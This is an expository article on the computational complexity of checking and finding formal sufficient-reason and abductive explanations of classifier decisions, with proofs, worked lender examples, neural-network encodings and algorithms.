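# The Computational Complexity of Checking Formal Explanations of Classifiers

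## Classifiers, sufficient reasons and complexity classes

A formal explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. For example, if an applicant's income and debts alone guarantee that a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, then changing the applicant's age, occupation or postcode would not change the result. This is a much stronger claim than saying that income and debts "mattered most", because it holds for all possible values of the other features. It is also much harder to verify, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each yes/no feature. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. For classifiers in general, checking a formal explanation is co-NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential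 time in the worst case.

### Features and completions

A feature is an attribute of the thing being classified, such as "has savings", with a finite set of at least two possible values. An instance assigns one value to each feature. The feature space 𝔽 is the set of all possible instances, so n yes/no features produce 2ⁿ instances. A classifier κ (kappa) is a function that assigns a class to every instance in 𝔽.

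Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, also assume that a computer can evaluate κ on any single instance in polynomial time. Common classifiers easily satisfy this assumption because a decision tree follows one path from root to leaf, and a neural network carries out a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Running the classifier once is therefore not what makes explanations hard to check. The feature space also contains instances that never occur, such as a pregnant man, and a guarantee over 𝔽 has to hold for those too.

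A small classifier with four binary features will serve as the example throughout:

κ = (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4)

For example, a lender might approve anyone with a steady job (f1) and savings (f2), and also anyone with a guarantor (f3) and collateral (f4). Of the sixteen instances, seven are in class 1 (approved) and nine are in class 0. The instance to explain is x = (1,1,1,1), an applicant who has all four, and κ(x) = 1.

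A completion of a set S of features is any instance that agrees with x on the features in S, whatever its values on the rest. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) writes the fixed part as a partial instance, with the placeholder ⊥ for each open feature. Here, S = {f1, f2} gives (1,1,⊥,⊥). With binary features, S has 2^(n − |S|) completions.

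### The sufficient reason

A set S is a sufficient reason for the decision κ(x) when every completion of S gets the same class as x. As a formula:

for all y in 𝔽: if y agrees with x on S, then κ(y) = κ(x).

Two candidate sets of equal size show how the test works.

| Completions of {f1, f2} | κ | Completions of {f1, f3} | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | (1,0,1,0) | **0** |
| (1,1,0,1) | 1 | (1,0,1,1) | 1 |
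| (1,1,1,0) | 1 | (1,1,1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1 | (1,1,1,1) | 1 |

The set {f1, f2} passes on all four completions. The set {f1, f3} passes on three but fails on (1,0,1,0), the applicant with a job and a guarantor but no savings or collateral, and this one counterexample disqualifies it.

Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, since the set of all features has x as its only completion. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, because every completion of the larger set is also a completion of the smaller one. In the example this gives seven sufficient reasons: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4}, the four sets of three features, and the full set. Most of them contain features that can be removed without losing sufficiency. An abductive explanation is a sufficient reason that is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient. To show that a sufficient reason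 S is minimal, it is enough to check that removing any single feature makes it insufficient, since if some smaller subset were sufficient, every set between it and S would be too. The decision on x has exactly two abductive explanations, {f1, f2} and {f3, f4}.

A subset-minimal explanation can have more features than a smallest one. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. For an applicant with a positive value on all four, the decision to admit has three abductive explanations: {work experience, grades}, {work experience, first-time application, entrance exam} and {first-time application, entrance exam, grades}. Both three-feature sets are subset-minimal because neither remains sufficient if any feature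 is removed, but only the pair is a smallest explanation, meaning one with the fewest features possible.

An explanation also applies to a particular instance, not to the whole classifier. For the rejected applicant (1,0,1,0), the only abductive explanation is {f2, f4}, because the missing savings rule out one route to approval and the missing collateral rules out the other. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such explanations local and contrast them with global ones, where a single set of features must be sufficient for every instance. For the lender's κ, only the full set of four features is sufficient for every instance, which is uninformative to an applicant. A local explanation can also be contrastive, meaning that it identifies features that could change the decision if they were free to vary.

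### A clash of names

Papers use the same terms for different things. Barceló and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues call any sufficient set a "sufficient reason", while Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve the term for subset-minimal ones. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page of a Python library for explaining tree-based models, also reserves it for minimal sets, but calls any sufficient set an "abductive explanation". Cooper and Amgoud use "abductive explanation" (AXp) only for the minimal sets, and call a sufficient set that need not be minimal a "weak abductive explanation" (wAXp). An AXp is also called a "prime implicant explanation", or PI-explanation, which *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists alongside "strong AXp" and "sufficient reason".

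The difference matters for complexity results because it changes the problem being solved. If sufficient reasons are minimal by definition, checking one means confirming both that the guarantee holds and that no feature is superfluous. From here on, a sufficient reason is any sufficient set, minimal or not, and an abductive explanation is a subset-minimal one, whatever terms the cited paper uses.

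### From prime implicants to explanations

The idea is much older than its use on classifiers. In Boolean logic, a term is a conjunction of variables and negated variables. A term is an implicant of a formula if the formula is true whenever the term is. W. V. Quine defined a prime implicant as an implicant that stops being one if any of its variables or negated variables is removed. The lender's formula has two prime implicants, "f1 and f2" and "f3 and f4".

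Artificial intelligence researchers used prime implicants in fault diagnosis well before anyone applied them to machine learning. Darwiche and Hirth recall the kernel diagnosis, a minimal statement about the health of some of a device's components such that any state of the device compatible with the statement is feasible given the observed behaviour. A kernel diagnosis closely resembles a sufficient reason, since in both cases a few fixed facts make the rest irrelevant, but an explanation is also tied to one instance x. The abductive explanations of a positive decision are the prime implicants of the classifier's formula that agree with x. For a negative decision, they are the prime implicants of the formula's negation that agree with x.

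Shih and colleagues applied this to classifiers in 2018. They began with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold. Such a classifier maps each instance to yes or no, so it has an equivalent Boolean function. They compiled that function into a decision diagram, a graph that is read from top to bottom and branches on one feature at a time. Standard algorithms can compute the prime implicants from the diagram. In one case study, the features were 16 key votes in the US House of Representatives and the class was the member's party. The decision for one Republican had 30 abductive explanations. The two shortest each fixed nine votes, and the other seven could then go either way without changing the decision. With 65,536 possible voting records, it was still feasible to check every one.

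Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, pointed out that the compiled diagram is exponentially large in the worst case and that the compilation method was specific to Bayesian networks. They encoded the classifier directly as a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and used a general-purpose solver for the reasoning. The word "abductive" comes from this second line of work. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here, the constraints that describe κ are the background theory, the feature values of x ("f1 = 1", "f2 = 1" and so on) are the available hypotheses, and the decision is the observation. An explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that, together with the theory, logically entails the decision. Abduction normally also requires the chosen hypotheses to be consistent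 with the theory, but this always holds here because x itself satisfies all of them. The method needs only a suitable encoding and a solver, so it also applies to other kinds of classifier, and Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated it on neural networks.

The best-known explanation tools offer something weaker than a sufficient reason. LIME fits a simple model to instances sampled near x, and SHAP scores features using the expected output when some of them are fixed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small decision tree for which SHAP assigns a score of zero to the one feature that settles the decision. Anchors comes closer because it returns a set of features, but those features only make the same decision highly likely under some assumed distribution and do not guarantee it.

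### The complexity classes

A decision problem is a yes/no question about any input of a certain form, such as "is this number prime?" Its difficulty is measured by how the number of steps needed to answer it grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For explanations, the input consists of a description of the classifier, an instance and a set S. The difficulty arises because the description is usually short compared with the feature space. If κ were given as a complete table of all 2ⁿ instances with their classes, the check would take a single pass through the table, which is quick relative to the length of that input.

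**P** is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a formula is true for given values of its variables, which can be done by working through the formula once.

**NP** is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a given formula true. Such an assignment is the proof, but finding one may require searching through exponentially many candidates.

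**co-NP**, by contrast, is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. An example is the tautology problem, deciding whether a given formula is true under every assignment. One falsifying assignment proves that it is not. Similarly, one counterexample proves that a set of features is not a sufficient reason. The instance (1,0,1,0) ruled out {f1, f3}, while confirming {f1, f2} from the table meant checking all four completions. With a hundred binary features, ten of them fixed, there would be more than 10²⁷ completions.

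Every problem in P belongs to both NP and co-NP. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than both and that NP and co-NP differ, but nobody has proved either claim. If NP and co-NP differ, no proof format gives every tautology a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

A **reduction** is a polynomial-time translation of one problem's inputs into another's that preserves the answer. For example, negating a formula reduces the tautology problem to the question "is this formula unsatisfiable?", because a formula is always true exactly when its negation never is. If problem A reduces to problem B, any fast algorithm for B gives a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

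A problem is **complete** for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. SAT is NP-complete and the tautology problem is co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for either would put all of NP and co-NP inside P. But completeness describes the worst inputs, and a complete problem can still have many easy ones. For example, the lender's κ is a formula that is easily seen to be satisfiable.

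An **oracle** is an imagined procedure that answers any question of a certain type in one step. Theorists use oracles to compare how hard problems are. For instance, an algorithm with an oracle for SAT can find a satisfying assignment for a formula with n variables. It first checks whether the formula is satisfiable. If so, it sets the first variable to 1 and checks again, changing the value to 0 if the formula is no longer satisfiable. It then does the same for each remaining variable, keeping the values already chosen, so it needs at most n + 1 calls. In practice, a SAT solver serves as the oracle, and the number of calls roughly measures the work.

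Oracles also lead to harder classes. Barceló and colleagues define **Σ2** (sigma-two) as the class of problems that fall into NP once an oracle for NP is available. A typical Σ2 question is whether there is a choice such that something holds for all responses. For example, is there a setting of f1 and f2 that makes κ true whatever f3 and f4 are? The answer is yes, because setting both f1 and f2 to 1 works. The question of whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features also has this form, with a choice of features followed by a condition on all completions. **Π2** (pi-two) contains the complements of the problems in Σ2. A typical Π2 question is whether every choice has a response that makes something hold. For example, is there, for every setting of f1 and f2, a setting of f3 and f4 that makes κ true? The answer is again yes, because f3 = f4 = 1 always works. Σ2 and Π2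 form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes with NP and co-NP on its first level. Complexity theorists believe that each level is strictly harder than the one below. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a Σ2-complete problem, even with a perfect SAT solver.

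## Why checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete

Given a description of a classifier κ, an instance x and a set S of features, the problem is to decide whether S is a sufficient reason for κ(x). This problem is co-NP-complete when κ may be any function computable in polynomial time. The proof first shows that the problem is in co-NP (membership) and then that every problem in co-NP reduces to it (hardness).

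### Membership

If S is not a sufficient reason, it has a completion y with κ(y) ≠ κ(x). This counterexample is the short proof that co-NP requires for a "no" answer, since it lists one value per feature. To check it, a computer confirms that y agrees with x on the features in S, then runs the classifier once on y and confirms that the result differs from κ(x).

The argument works for any number of classes and for features with more than two values, but it requires κ to run in polynomial time. Some classifiers don't meet this requirement. For example, computing a probability in a large Bayesian network can be intractable, so a counterexample for a classifier built on one may be short but slow to check.

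### Hardness

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a disjunction of literals, such as "p or not q". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a conjunction of clauses. Satisfiability is NP-complete even for CNF formulas, so deciding whether a CNF formula is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete. We can therefore prove that checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-hard by reducing CNF unsatisfiability to it.

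Take any CNF formula φ with variables v = (v1, …, vm). Build a classifier with m + 1 binary features, one for each variable and an extra one called z:

κ(v, z) = φ(v) and z

The instance to explain has the value 0 for every feature. Its class is 0, because z = 0. The candidate is the empty set, which fixes nothing, so every instance in the feature space is a completion of it. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when κ is 0 everywhere. There are two cases:

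- If φ is unsatisfiable, φ(v) is 0 for every v. Then κ is 0 on every instance and the empty set is a sufficient reason.
- If φ is satisfiable, some v makes it true. Then the instance (v, 1) is in class 1, so it is a counterexample and the empty set is not a sufficient reason.

Writing down κ takes only slightly longer than copying φ, so a fast algorithm for checking sufficient reasons would give a fast algorithm for unsatisfiability, and hence for every problem in co-NP.

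The extra feature z guarantees that the all-0 instance is in class 0. Without z, the instance's class would be φ(0, …, 0), which might be 1. In that case, the empty set would be sufficient only if φ were true under every assignment.

The proof also works for nonempty explanations. If we add a dummy feature d that κ ignores and propose {d} as the explanation, the completions of {d} still include every combination of v and z, so {d} is sufficient exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Adding ten dummy features gives a ten-feature candidate in the same way.

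In this construction, {z} is always a sufficient reason for the decision, because z = 0 forces class 0 whatever φ is. More generally, finding a sufficient reason is always easy, since the set of all features is one, but confirming that a particular smaller set is sufficient can be hard. Cooper and Amgoud accordingly classify finding a sufficient reason as polynomial and testing a given set as co-NP-complete.

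The classifier κ is a CNF formula, with z as one of its clauses, so the problem is already hard for classifiers in this simple format, but only for decisions of class 0. For a decision of class 1, S is sufficient if the fixed values alone make every clause true (apart from clauses like "p or not p", which are always true), and one pass through the formula can check this. *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes the reverse for formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are disjunctions of conjunctions, like the lender's κ. Negative decisions of these classifiers are easy to explain, while positive ones are intractable in general unless P = NP.

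### A worked example

Let φ = (p or q) and (not p or q) and (not q). The table gives the value of each clause under all four assignments.

| p | q | p or q | not p or q | not q | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |

Every row has a false clause, so φ is unsatisfiable. The classifier κ(p, q, z) = φ(p, q) ∧ z therefore puts all eight instances in class 0, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for its decision on (0,0,0).

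Dropping the last clause leaves (p or q) and (not p or q). Both are true when p = 0 and q = 1. Setting z = 1 as well gives the instance (0,1,1), which the new classifier puts in class 1. This is a counterexample, so the empty set is no longer a sufficient reason. The only other counterexample is (1,1,1).

### Refuting and confirming

Anyone can verify the counterexample (0,1,1) by running the classifier once, however long it took to find. Confirming a sufficient reason requires showing that every completion gets the same classification. Sometimes a short argument is enough. In the original φ, the clause "not q" forces q = 0, "p or q" then forces p = 1, and these values make "not p or q" false, which proves that φ is unsatisfiable without a truth table. But if NP and co-NP differ, no proof format gives every correct explanation a certificate that an auditor could check quickly.

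An applicant who disputes the bank's explanation can refute it with one instance that agrees with the application on the stated features but gets a different decision. To defend the explanation, the bank has to rule out all such instances. A search that finds no counterexample confirms the explanation only if it covered every completion or if a logical argument rules out a counterexample among the rest.

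### Neural networks

The hardness proof uses a logical formula as the classifier, but it carries over to neural networks because a network can compute any such formula. Barceló and colleagues prove this for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of units feeds into the next. Their units apply the function relu(t) = max(0, t) to a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. When all inputs are 0 or 1, such units compute the logical operations as follows:

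- not a = relu(1 − a)
- a1 and … and ak = relu(a1 + … + ak − (k − 1))
- a1 or … or ak = relu(1 − relu(1 − a1 − … − ak))

In the formula for "and", the inputs sum to k only if all k of them are 1. Subtracting k − 1 then leaves 1. Otherwise, it leaves 0 or a negative number, which relu turns into 0. In the formula for "or", the inner unit outputs 1 only if all the inputs are 0, and the outer unit negates that output.

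Barceló and colleagues turn a whole formula into a network by replacing each logical operation with such units. They insert units that copy a value wherever it has to skip a layer. They connect every unit to all units in the previous layer and give the unneeded connections a weight of zero. The final unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The translation takes polynomial time, so checking a sufficient reason is at least as hard for these networks as it is for formulas. Since a network also runs in polynomial time, the problem, which they call CheckSufficientReason, is co-NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons.

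Their proof starts from the tautology problem instead of unsatisfiability. It translates a formula into a network and evaluates the network on the all-0 instance. If the result is 0, the formula is not a tautology. If the result is 1, the formula is a tautology exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision. This test serves the same purpose as z above.

The hardness does not come from depth. Barceló and colleagues point out that their hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers, and for κ(v, z) = φ(v) and z a single hidden layer is enough. For each clause, include a unit that computes

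u = relu(1 − number of true literals in the clause)

This unit gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "not p or q", the number of true literals is (1 − p) + q, so u = relu(p − q). Another unit copies z. The network outputs class 1 when

z − (sum of all the u's) − ½ ≥ 0

With binary inputs, this happens only if z = 1 and no clause is false. In the two-clause formula, the counterexample (0,1,1) gives u = 0 for both clauses, so the left-hand side is ½ and the class is 1. The instance (0,0,0) makes "p or q" false, so the left-hand side is −1½ and the class is 0.

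### Continuous inputs

Barceló and colleagues consider only binary inputs, but many classifiers take real numbers, such as income or pixel brightness. Cooper and Marques-Silva allow real-valued features, each with a lower and an upper bound. Both parts of the proof then need fixing.

When features are real-valued, a counterexample might contain numbers with endless decimals, so it might not be short enough to prove membership in co-NP. For ReLU networks, however, a short counterexample exists whenever there is one at all. Each unit either outputs 0 or passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Fixing which units do which makes the whole network a linear function, and the counterexamples consistent with that choice are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities. If such a system has a solution, it has one made up of fractions whose length is polynomial in the size of the network. The argument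 does not extend to networks with smooth units such as sigmoids, which have no linear pieces. On a computer, though, a real-valued feature is usually a 32-bit or 64-bit number, so the feature space is finite and every counterexample is short.

Hardness is difficult to prove because the units no longer compute the logical operations when their inputs lie between 0 and 1. For the unsatisfiable formula φ from the table, at p = q = ½ and z = 1, the units for "p or q" and "not p or q" both give 0, and the unit for "not q" gives ½. The left-hand side is then 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, which is just enough for class 1, so the network has a counterexample even though φ has no satisfying assignment.

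We can solve this problem by penalizing fractional values. For each variable v, we subtract its distance to the nearest integer from the left-hand side. ReLU units can compute this distance, because it equals relu(v) − relu(2v − 1) when v is between 0 and 1. In the example, the two penalties of ½ bring the left-hand side down to −1, so the false counterexample disappears. In general, if some instance still gets class 1, then the u's and the distances add up to at most ½, because z is at most 1. Rounding every variable to 0 or 1 changes each u by at most the sum of the distances, so each u stays at ½ or below. But after rounding, each u is 0 or 1, so they must all be 0, and the rounded values satisfy φ. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore co-NP-complete for ReLU networks with continuous inputs too.

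### White boxes and black boxes

So far the classifier has been a white box, meaning that whoever checks the explanation has the full classifier as a formula, a program or a table of network weights. Complexity classes such as co-NP apply to this setting. A black box only returns a class for each instance submitted to it, as when a company offers its classifier through a website. The natural measure of difficulty is then the number of queries needed to check the explanation.

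For a black box with n binary features, verifying with certainty that a candidate with k features is sufficient requires querying all 2^(n − k) completions. Suppose a procedure has queried all but one, and every answer was κ(x). Two possible classifiers match all these answers, but only one of them also returns κ(x) on the last completion. The candidate is sufficient only for that classifier, and the procedure can't distinguish the two without querying the last completion.

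The table shows how long this takes at a million queries per second, with ten features fixed.

| Features | Completions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 million | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39 trillion years |

With truly continuous features, no finite number of queries is enough.

Random queries help only if counterexamples are common. If 1% of the completions are counterexamples, 500 random queries have a more than 99% chance of finding one. But if only one of the completions in the last row is a counterexample, even 10¹⁸ queries have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

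The query bound does not depend on P ≠ NP, but it assumes that nothing is known about κ beyond the answers to the queries. If the lender discloses that a "yes" on any feature never hurts an applicant, a single query for (1,1,0,0) confirms {f1, f2}, because the other three completions are at least as favourable.

Cooper and Amgoud write that exhaustive search is the only way to test an explanation when the classifier is a black box or a deep neural network that nobody can realistically write down as a function. The argument above proves this for black boxes, but the claim is too strong for neural networks. A developer who has the weights can use a solver that uses the network's structure to rule out many completions at once. This may still take too long for a large network, but that depends on the network and the solver, not on the query bound.

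### Who proved it

The mathematics behind this result is much older than research on explanations. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, which implies that unsatisfiability and tautology are co-NP-complete. Researchers in knowledge compilation, who translate formulas into formats that make reasoning easier, had already studied the check itself under the name "implicant check".

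Barceló and colleagues proved the result for multilayer perceptron classifiers in 2020 and described it as "easy". Later papers usually credit Cooper and Marques-Silva, who published a paper in 2021 and a journal article in 2023. Cooper and Amgoud cite both, while Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui cite only the 2021 paper in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024).

The central theorems of that paper concern finding an abductive explanation, but they contain everything needed for the result. Cooper and Marques-Silva observe that the tautology problem, deciding whether a classifier always gives the positive class, is in co-NP because a computer can verify a counterexample in polynomial time. They also show that a classifier always gives the positive class exactly when an arbitrarily chosen instance is positive and the empty set explains that decision. Since the tautology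 problem is co-NP-complete, so is testing a sufficient reason.

### From hardness to alternatives

Researchers often cite the theorem as a reason to settle for something less than an exact check. Amgoud and colleagues begin with the observation that legislators want people to receive explanations of automated decisions, and ask how this can be reconciled with the intractability of computing them. They discuss two answers. One is to explain a simpler surrogate model that imitates the classifier, and the other is to give explanations that hold only on part of the feature space. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

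1. Checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete for arbitrary classifiers.
2. P ≠ NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm is correct on every input.
3. The classifiers that people want to explain include hard cases.
4. Hard cases take too long to check in practice.
5. People affected by a decision should get an explanation anyway.

The conclusion is that we need either simpler classifiers or weaker guarantees.

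The theorem covers checking for arbitrary classifiers of any size. For some families, such as decision trees and linear classifiers, the check takes polynomial time. The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to explain. A single network with binary inputs has finitely many pairs of an instance and a candidate set, so a finite table could in principle hold all the answers. Complexity theory describes how the work grows across a family of classifiers, so it doesn't give the running time for a particular one.

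P ≠ NP is still unproved as of late 2026. If P = NP, a polynomial-time check exists for every white-box classifier, though it could still be too slow to use. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and some running times lie between polynomial and exponential. Showing that the check takes exponential time requires a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve satisfiability with three literals per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since κ has only one more feature than φ has variables, the time needed to check a sufficient reason would then grow exponentially with the number of features. An even stronger version of the hypothesis implies that no algorithm for CNF classifiers is much faster than trying every completion in the worst case.

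It is much less certain that the classifiers people use include hard cases. The classifiers in the proof have an arbitrary formula built into them, and no bank would deliberately train such a classifier. Trained classifiers might have regularities that make them easier to check, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they do. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a classifier is to interpret in practice.

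Parameterized complexity is the study of whether a problem becomes manageable when some quantity is small, even if the rest of the input is large. The number of open features is one such quantity. If a candidate leaves only 20 binary features open, it has about a million completions, and a computer can try them all whether the classifier has 30 features or 3,000. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) gives a parameterized analysis for decision trees, decision sets and decision lists, and a general algorithmic theorem for Boolean circuits.

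This finer analysis can also reveal differences that classification by NP and co-NP does not. Barceló and colleagues use it to compare shallow and deep networks on the related question of whether changing at most k features can change the decision. The question is NP-complete even for networks with few layers, so ordinary complexity classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. With k as the parameter, and with limits on the precision of the weights, they show that the question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on an unproved assumption about parameterized classes, similar in kind to P ≠ NP.

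A hardness proof alone does not show that a solver will take too long in practice. SAT solvers routinely handle large formulas even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that solvers make some types of classifier effectively tractable, but say that success with neural networks has been limited to relatively small ones. The case for alternatives therefore depends more on how solvers perform on a given type of classifier than on the theorem.

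The premise that people should get an explanation is legal and moral, and it does not imply that the explanation has to be a sufficient reason over the whole feature space. A loan applicant might benefit more from knowing what to change to get the loan. The premise also does not imply that a weaker guarantee is enough, because a set of features that usually determines the decision can mislead an applicant for whom it does not. Amgoud and colleagues also mention a justification for using samples that does not depend on hardness: developers train a classifier on a dataset and not on the whole feature space, so it is consistent to explain it from a dataset too. But the classifier will also decide on applicants who are not in the dataset, and an explanation that holds only within the dataset guarantees nothing about them.

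## Finding minimal and smallest explanations

To explain a decision, a program has to find a set of features, not just check one that someone has proposed. The set of all features always works, but an applicant learns nothing from hearing that the whole application form determined the result. A program can find a minimal abductive explanation with one check per feature. Finding a smallest explanation is generally much harder, because the problem is Σ2-complete.

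### The deletion algorithm

Cooper and Marques-Silva find an abductive explanation with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with S as the set of all features.
2. Take each feature in turn, in any order, and check whether S without it is still a sufficient reason. If so, remove it from S.
3. Return S once every feature has had its turn.

Each check is one oracle call, in which a SAT solver looks for a counterexample. With n features, the algorithm makes n calls.

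The returned set is sufficient because the algorithm only removes a feature after confirming that the rest still guarantee the decision. The set is also minimal, meaning that removing any feature i from it breaks the guarantee. The algorithm kept i because the set S it had at that point was not sufficient without i. Later steps only removed features, so the returned set without i is a subset of S without i. Sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features never breaks it, so if the smaller set were sufficient, the larger one would be too. Monotonicity is therefore why the algorithm only has to test each feature once. It fails for guarantees that only hold with high probability.

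The lender's classifier κ = (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4) shows how the order matters. The instance is again (1,1,1,1).

| Step | Order f1, f2, f3, f4 | Order f4, f3, f2, f1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {f2, f3, f4} is sufficient: drop f1 | {f1, f2, f3} is sufficient: drop f4 |
| 2 | {f3, f4} is sufficient: drop f2 | {f1, f2} is sufficient: drop f3 |
| 3 | {f4} fails on (0,0,0,1): keep f3 | {f1} fails on (1,0,0,0): keep f2 |
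| 4 | {f3} fails on (0,0,1,0): keep f4 | {f2} fails on (0,1,0,0): keep f1 |
| Result | {f3, f4} | {f1, f2} |

The algorithm can find any abductive explanation if it tests the features in the right order. If it first tests all the features outside the explanation, it drops them all and then has to keep the rest. A lender can therefore choose an order that reflects its preferences. For example, it can first test the features that applicants can't change, so that they stay in the explanation only if they're needed.

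Testing features in a bad order can produce a large explanation. Suppose a classifier approves anyone who has f1, and also anyone who has all of f2 to f100. For an applicant with all hundred features, {f1} is an abductive explanation. But if the algorithm tests f1 first, it drops f1 and returns the other 99 features. That set is also minimal, since removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee of approval.

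### Saving oracle calls

If the explanation is small compared with n, most calls in the deletion algorithm remove one feature each, so removing features in blocks is faster. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for conflicting constraints, splits the features into halves and tries to discard one half at once, splitting further if that fails.

A simple binary search shows why this saves calls. The search takes the features in some order and looks for the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient. By monotonicity, every longer stretch is also sufficient, so the search finds the shortest one in about log₂ n calls. That stretch would not be sufficient without its last feature, so the search keeps this feature, discards everything after it, and repeats on the features before it with the kept features fixed. Each round adds one feature to the explanation, and the search ends when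 the kept features are sufficient by themselves. For an image of 784 pixels with an explanation of 20, this takes at most about 210 calls, while plain deletion takes 784. If the explanation has several hundred pixels, plain deletion needs fewer calls.

The algorithm can also make fewer solver calls by using unsatisfiable cores. When a SAT solver shows that no counterexample exists, it can return such a core, which is a subset of the constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. The proof doesn't depend on fixed features outside the core, so the algorithm can drop them all without testing each one. For the lender, the algorithm first checks whether {f2, f3, f4} is sufficient. If the solver's proof uses only f3 = 1 and f4 = 1, the algorithm can drop f2 as well. A core need not be minimal, so the algorithm still has to test the remaining features.

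### What each task costs

For classifiers that may be any polynomial-time function, the costs are as follows.

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find any sufficient reason | trivial |
| Check that a set is a sufficient reason | co-NP-complete |
| Check that a set is an abductive explanation | DP-complete |
| Find an abductive explanation | in FP^NP, with n oracle calls |
| Decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists | Σ2-complete |

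Cooper and Amgoud describe FP^NP as the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT oracle and whose output is an object, such as a set, rather than just yes or no. Finding an abductive explanation is in this class because the deletion algorithm does it with polynomially many calls.

Finding a minimal explanation can't be easy if checking one is hard, because the search returns the empty set exactly when the classifier is constant. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that, for positive decisions, finding an abductive explanation takes polynomial time exactly when testing for a tautology does. They assume that setting some of a classifier's features to constants gives another classifier in the same family.

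An abductive explanation must be sufficient, and each of its features must be needed. Whether the set is sufficient is a co-NP question, and sufficiency may have no short proof. Whether every feature is needed is an NP question, because one counterexample per feature proves it. For the lender's {f1, f2}, the rejected instances (0,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) prove that both features are needed, and an auditor can verify them by running the classifier twice. Checking an abductive explanation is therefore in DP, the class of problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when the answers to one NP question and one co-NP question are both "yes".

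Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that the problem is DP-complete for random forests, which classify by a majority vote of decision trees. They start from a known DP-complete problem, deciding whether a term is a prime implicant of a formula in disjunctive normal form. Given a formula with n terms, they build one tree per term, which votes 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise, and add n − 1 trees that always vote 1. Class 1 then gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes if any term is true and only n − 1 otherwise, so the forest computes the formula. The lender's κ has two terms, so it becomes a forest of three trees. Since a forest runs in polynomial time, the hardness result also covers general classifiers. The membership argument covers them too, because it only needs counterexamples that are quick to check.

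### Why a smallest explanation is harder

Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features is Σ2-complete for multilayer perceptrons. The following reduction shows why the problem is Σ2-hard for general classifiers.

Take a formula φ(u, w) and ask whether some setting of u = (u1, …, um) makes φ true for every setting of w. This is the standard Σ2-complete problem. Build a classifier with two features, ai and bi, for each ui, and one feature for each variable in w. It applies these rules in order:

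1. If ai = bi = 0 for some i, the class is 0.
2. Otherwise, if ai = bi = 1 for some i, the class is 1.
3. Otherwise, exactly one feature in each pair is 1. Set ui = ai for every i, and the class is φ(u, w).

The instance to explain has the value 1 for every feature, so its class is 1. The question is whether it has a sufficient reason with at most m features. Such a set must contain a feature from every pair, because otherwise both features of some pair could become 0, which gives class 0. Since there are m pairs, the set contains exactly one feature from each and none from w. It therefore encodes a setting of u, where ui is true if the set contains ai and false if it contains bi. The class can change only if every paired feature outside the set becomes 0, and the class is then φ(u, w) for that u and an arbitrary w. So the set is sufficient exactly when φ(u, w) is true for every w.

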